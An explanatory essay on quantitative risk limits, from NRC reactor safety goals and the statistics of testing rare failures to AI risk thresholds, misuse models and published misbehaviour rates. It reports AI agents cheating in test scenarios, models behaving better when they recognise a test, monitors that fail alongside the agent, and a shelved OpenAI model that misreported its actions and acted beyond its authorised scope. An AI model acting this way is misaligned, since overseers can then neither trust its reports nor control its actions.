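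Estimating how often a reactor's core would be damaged is easier than estimating how many people would die as a result. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes how the agency came to use simpler benchmarks in place of the health objectives. The commissioners called a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". In a fleet of 100 reactors exactly at that level, the chance of at least one core being damaged would be about 1% a year.

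The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but it didn't define a large release, so nobody could have audited the limit. NRC staff worked on a definition for years. They eventually found that any definition combined with that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop in 1993. The staff turned instead to core damage frequency and the chance that the containment building fails after core damage, which they aimed to keep to no more than 1 in 10.

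The commissioners also decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They are still part of many decisions. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC explains how it judges a change to an existing plant, such as less frequent testing of a pump:

| Calculated increase in core damage probability per year | How the NRC treats the request |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 1 in a million | It considers the change, usually without needing the plant's total |
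| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | It would not normally consider the change |

The lines between these regions are "intentionally blurry", and the agency examines a request more carefully the closer it is to a line. The plant's owner must also show that the change preserves several layers of defence, because a model can leave out accidents that nobody has thought of.

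Numerical risk limits for new reactors may soon become less uniform. In April 2026 the NRC published an optional licensing route that is less prescriptive than the existing ones, which remain available, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants who choose it propose their own risk measures and performance objectives, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains. This somewhat resembles the EU code of practice, under which AI companies define their own risk tiers. But a reactor needs an NRC licence before it can operate, whereas an AI company can release a model without the AI Office's approval.

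### The rule of three

When there are no component failure probabilities to multiply, evaluators can instead run the whole system many times and count the failures. If none occur, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level.

Let *p* be the probability of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

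(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A company that wants to show a failure rate below one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures.

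### Why testing can't reach the aviation figure

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long flight software would have to be tested before it failed. They assumed a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. With one copy of the system on test, the expected wait for the first failure is more than 1.1 million years. With ten copies it is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years.

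Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of avoiding the wait. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They tried this with published data on six programs, generously assuming that the trend would continue. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together in about three runs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

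Even a long test may not reveal that the versions' failures are related. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once per 100,000 hours, so independent versions should fail together extremely rarely. If joint failures actually happen once per 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce one, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

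Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept lower reliability requirements for such software or give up on proving reliability by experiment. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

### What changes with an AI agent

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can cheaply copy the system they are testing. If a trial takes an agent ten minutes, three million trials would take one copy 57 years but 1,000 copies only three weeks. A person or software must also judge whether each trial went wrong. Still, developers could support a claim of one failure per million tasks if running enough trials were the only difficulty.

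Unfortunately, the rule of three depends on assumptions that AI agents often break:

| Assumption | How it fails for an AI agent |
| --- | --- |
| The trials resemble real use | Users bring tasks that the testers never thought of |
| The trials are independent | Many trials are variants of one scenario and share its weak points |
| The system stays the same | The developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools |
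| Nobody is trying to cause a failure | Attackers search for an input that works and then reuse it |
| The system behaves alike in tests and in use | A model may recognise a test and behave better |

A test's effective sample size can be much smaller than its number of trials if the trials aren't independent. Three million trials might consist of 3,000 scenarios run 1,000 times each. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the company has effectively run only 3,000 trials, and its upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

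Attackers can make the failure rate of an AI safeguard misleading, which is not a problem for pumps. A safeguard might fail on only one in a million randomly chosen prompts, but an attacker who finds that prompt can send it a thousand times and post it online.

Developers can reduce some of these difficulties by drawing test tasks from real use, with users' permission, and by letting a finding expire when the model changes. But if a model behaves well because it recognises the test, more trials of the same kind don't help. Developers then need other evidence, such as from monitoring the model in actual use.

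A developer who uses a second model to monitor an AI agent also can't assume that the two fail independently. Suppose the agent does something unauthorised in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 violations. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected violation per 100,000 tasks. But if the monitor is a similar model and fails in the same situations, it could miss most of the violations, and the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. The developer would have to test the monitor on the kinds of violation the agent actually commits.

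### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examined how other industries use risk limits and whether AI companies should do the same. AI companies did not seem to use such limits in mid-2024. Those that had defined when a model was too dangerous to release had based the definition on the model's capabilities.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they address harm, which is what people care about. A capability threshold doesn't by itself justify accepting a score of 40% on a hacking test but not 50%. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that the model's risk is tolerable. The arguments against risk thresholds are that AI risk estimates are unreliable, and that choosing an acceptable number of deaths is a moral and political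 decision that a company has no special right to make.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company sets a risk threshold, uses it to work out its capability thresholds, and relies mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. The NRC did roughly the same when it made core damage frequency subsidiary to its health objectives.

An invented example shows how the calculation could go. A company decides that its model may add no more than $20 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks. It estimates that 200 criminals a year will try to use the model, that its safeguards will fail to stop 10% of them, and that a successful attack costs $5 million on average. If *s* is the share of the remaining 20 criminals who succeed because of the model, the expected damage is

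200 × 0.10 × *s* × $5 million = *s* × $100 million

To stay within the limit, *s* can be at most 20%. Experts then judge which score on a hacking benchmark corresponds to a 20% success rate, and that score becomes the capability threshold. If the safeguards let through 20% of the criminals instead of 10%, *s* can be at most 10%, so the threshold must be lower.

The estimates of how many criminals will try, and of what a score means in practice, would be hard to audit, but at least they would be written down. By contrast, Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress comes with no estimate of how much harm a doubling would cause.

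### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators have built much more detailed versions of this calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a general method to a set of attack scenarios:

1. The researchers estimate the risk from each scenario without AI. They break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that real attackers use.
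2. They choose indicators of what AI can do, including scores on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench.
3. Human experts and language models estimate how a given level of performance would change each risk factor in the scenario.
4. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities, combines the estimates. The researchers draw many random samples from it to get a range of possible harm.

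The main result is the proportion by which AI increases expected harm. The researchers also work out which factors and which stages of an attack contribute most to that increase, and which factors contribute most to the uncertainty. An evaluator could use that last result to decide what to study next.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), draws on probabilistic risk analysis and on earlier methods for gathering expert judgement about critical infrastructure. Those fields normally ask experts when data are scarce. An aircraft engineer estimating a valve's failure rate has usually seen many valves fail. Experts estimating how AI models affect criminal activity have less evidence, because the models have existed for only months and criminals don't report their results.

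Language models make it practical to repeat the exercise whenever a new AI model comes out. The researchers sensibly compared the language models' estimates with the human ones, but agreement between them would not prove that either is right. It is weak evidence if the language models learned from the same published opinions as the experts.

### How wide the estimates get

Multiplying uncertain factors produces a much less certain result. The invented company multiplies four: the number of criminals, the share that gets past the safeguards, the success rate and the cost of an attack. Its new model scores below the threshold, and the experts' best estimate of *s* is 10%, so the expected damage is $10 million, half the limit.

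Now suppose the experts are 90% sure that the true value of each factor lies between a third of their estimate and three times it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3<sup>√4</sup> = 9 either way, so its 90% range runs from about $1.1 million to $90 million.

The average of this distribution is about $24 million, because a few very bad outcomes raise it. So the company is within its $20 million limit by the middle estimate but over it by the average. The NRC chose to use averages for reactors. An AI company that adopts a risk threshold should also decide which estimate to use before it sees the result.

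Critics object that such models make guesses look like measurements. A reader who sees "$10 million a year" may forget that one of the factors was a guess about criminals. The range also understates the uncertainty. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about the values in a model from uncertainty about whether it is the right model and whether it leaves something out. The hypothetical company's range covers only the first kind, so it would not account for an attack that nobody had imagined.

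The usual reply is that a judgement without numbers is just as uncertain. "We consider the risk low" depends on the same hunch about criminals, but leaves it unstated, so nobody can examine or dispute it. The NRC's safety advisers made a similar case in 1979. They accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main basis for a decision, but thought numerical goals would provide "important yardsticks" for that judgement.

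The reply is a convincing reason to calculate and publish the numbers with their ranges and assumptions, but a less convincing reason to let a number alone decide whether a company releases a model. Nuclear regulators don't base decisions on their benchmarks alone, even though they have far better data on pumps than anyone has on AI misuse.

### Measured rates without limits

Measuring how often a model misbehaves in a test is much easier than estimating the harm it will do, and several organisations now publish such rates. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that sends chatbots thousands of hazardous prompts and grades each chatbot from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most grades are relative. A system rated "Good" gives roughly as many unsafe answers as a set of reference models, so its grade could change if MLCommons picked different ones. "Excellent" has an absolute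 limit of fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers. By the rule of three, getting no unsafe answers to 3,000 independent prompts would be enough to support that claim for prompts of the same kind.

The limit is a target for the benchmark, and no regulator requires it. No one derived it from an acceptable amount of harm, as British regulators tried to do for Concorde.

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker shows how often AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs.

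A buyer can reasonably conclude from the tracker that the best and worst of these agents behave very differently, but can't tell whether a rate of 0.8% is good enough, because no standard sets a pass mark. That rate might be acceptable for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but for one that makes 10,000 payments a day it would mean 80 incidents daily. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because the test is designed to elicit cheating.

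An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a high rate of cheating in one of them. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average exactly 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem. A useful limit would therefore apply to each scenario as well as to the average, much as the FAA's limit applies to each kind of failure.

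### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" OpenAI had set for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the fullest explanation in an interview with the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Jain said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on "scope authorization", because it would continue with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

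OpenAI shelved a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Because the company gave up something valuable, this is fairly strong evidence that its internal standard has some influence on its decisions.

However, the public knows very little about the standard. Jain's account gives the two areas and the direction of the change, but not the tests, the scores or the limit. Gangwar (2026) gave the same news a much more alarming headline, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Without a published rate, readers can't tell whether the model misreported its actions in one task in ten or one in 10,000.

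A standard of "no worse than the previous model" is easy to pass if the previous model was poor, a weakness that an absolute limit would not have. It also needs a rule for judging whether a difference could be due to chance. For example, eight deceptive answers in 1,000 runs of one model and ten in 1,000 runs of another are too close to show that either model is worse.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had an encouragingly low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. But cheating on a task is different from acting without permission, and Gray Swan's scenarios are different from OpenAI's release tests. Outsiders can't check whether the newer model met the limit its predecessor failed to meet unless OpenAI publishes that limit, the number of runs and both models' scores on the same tests.
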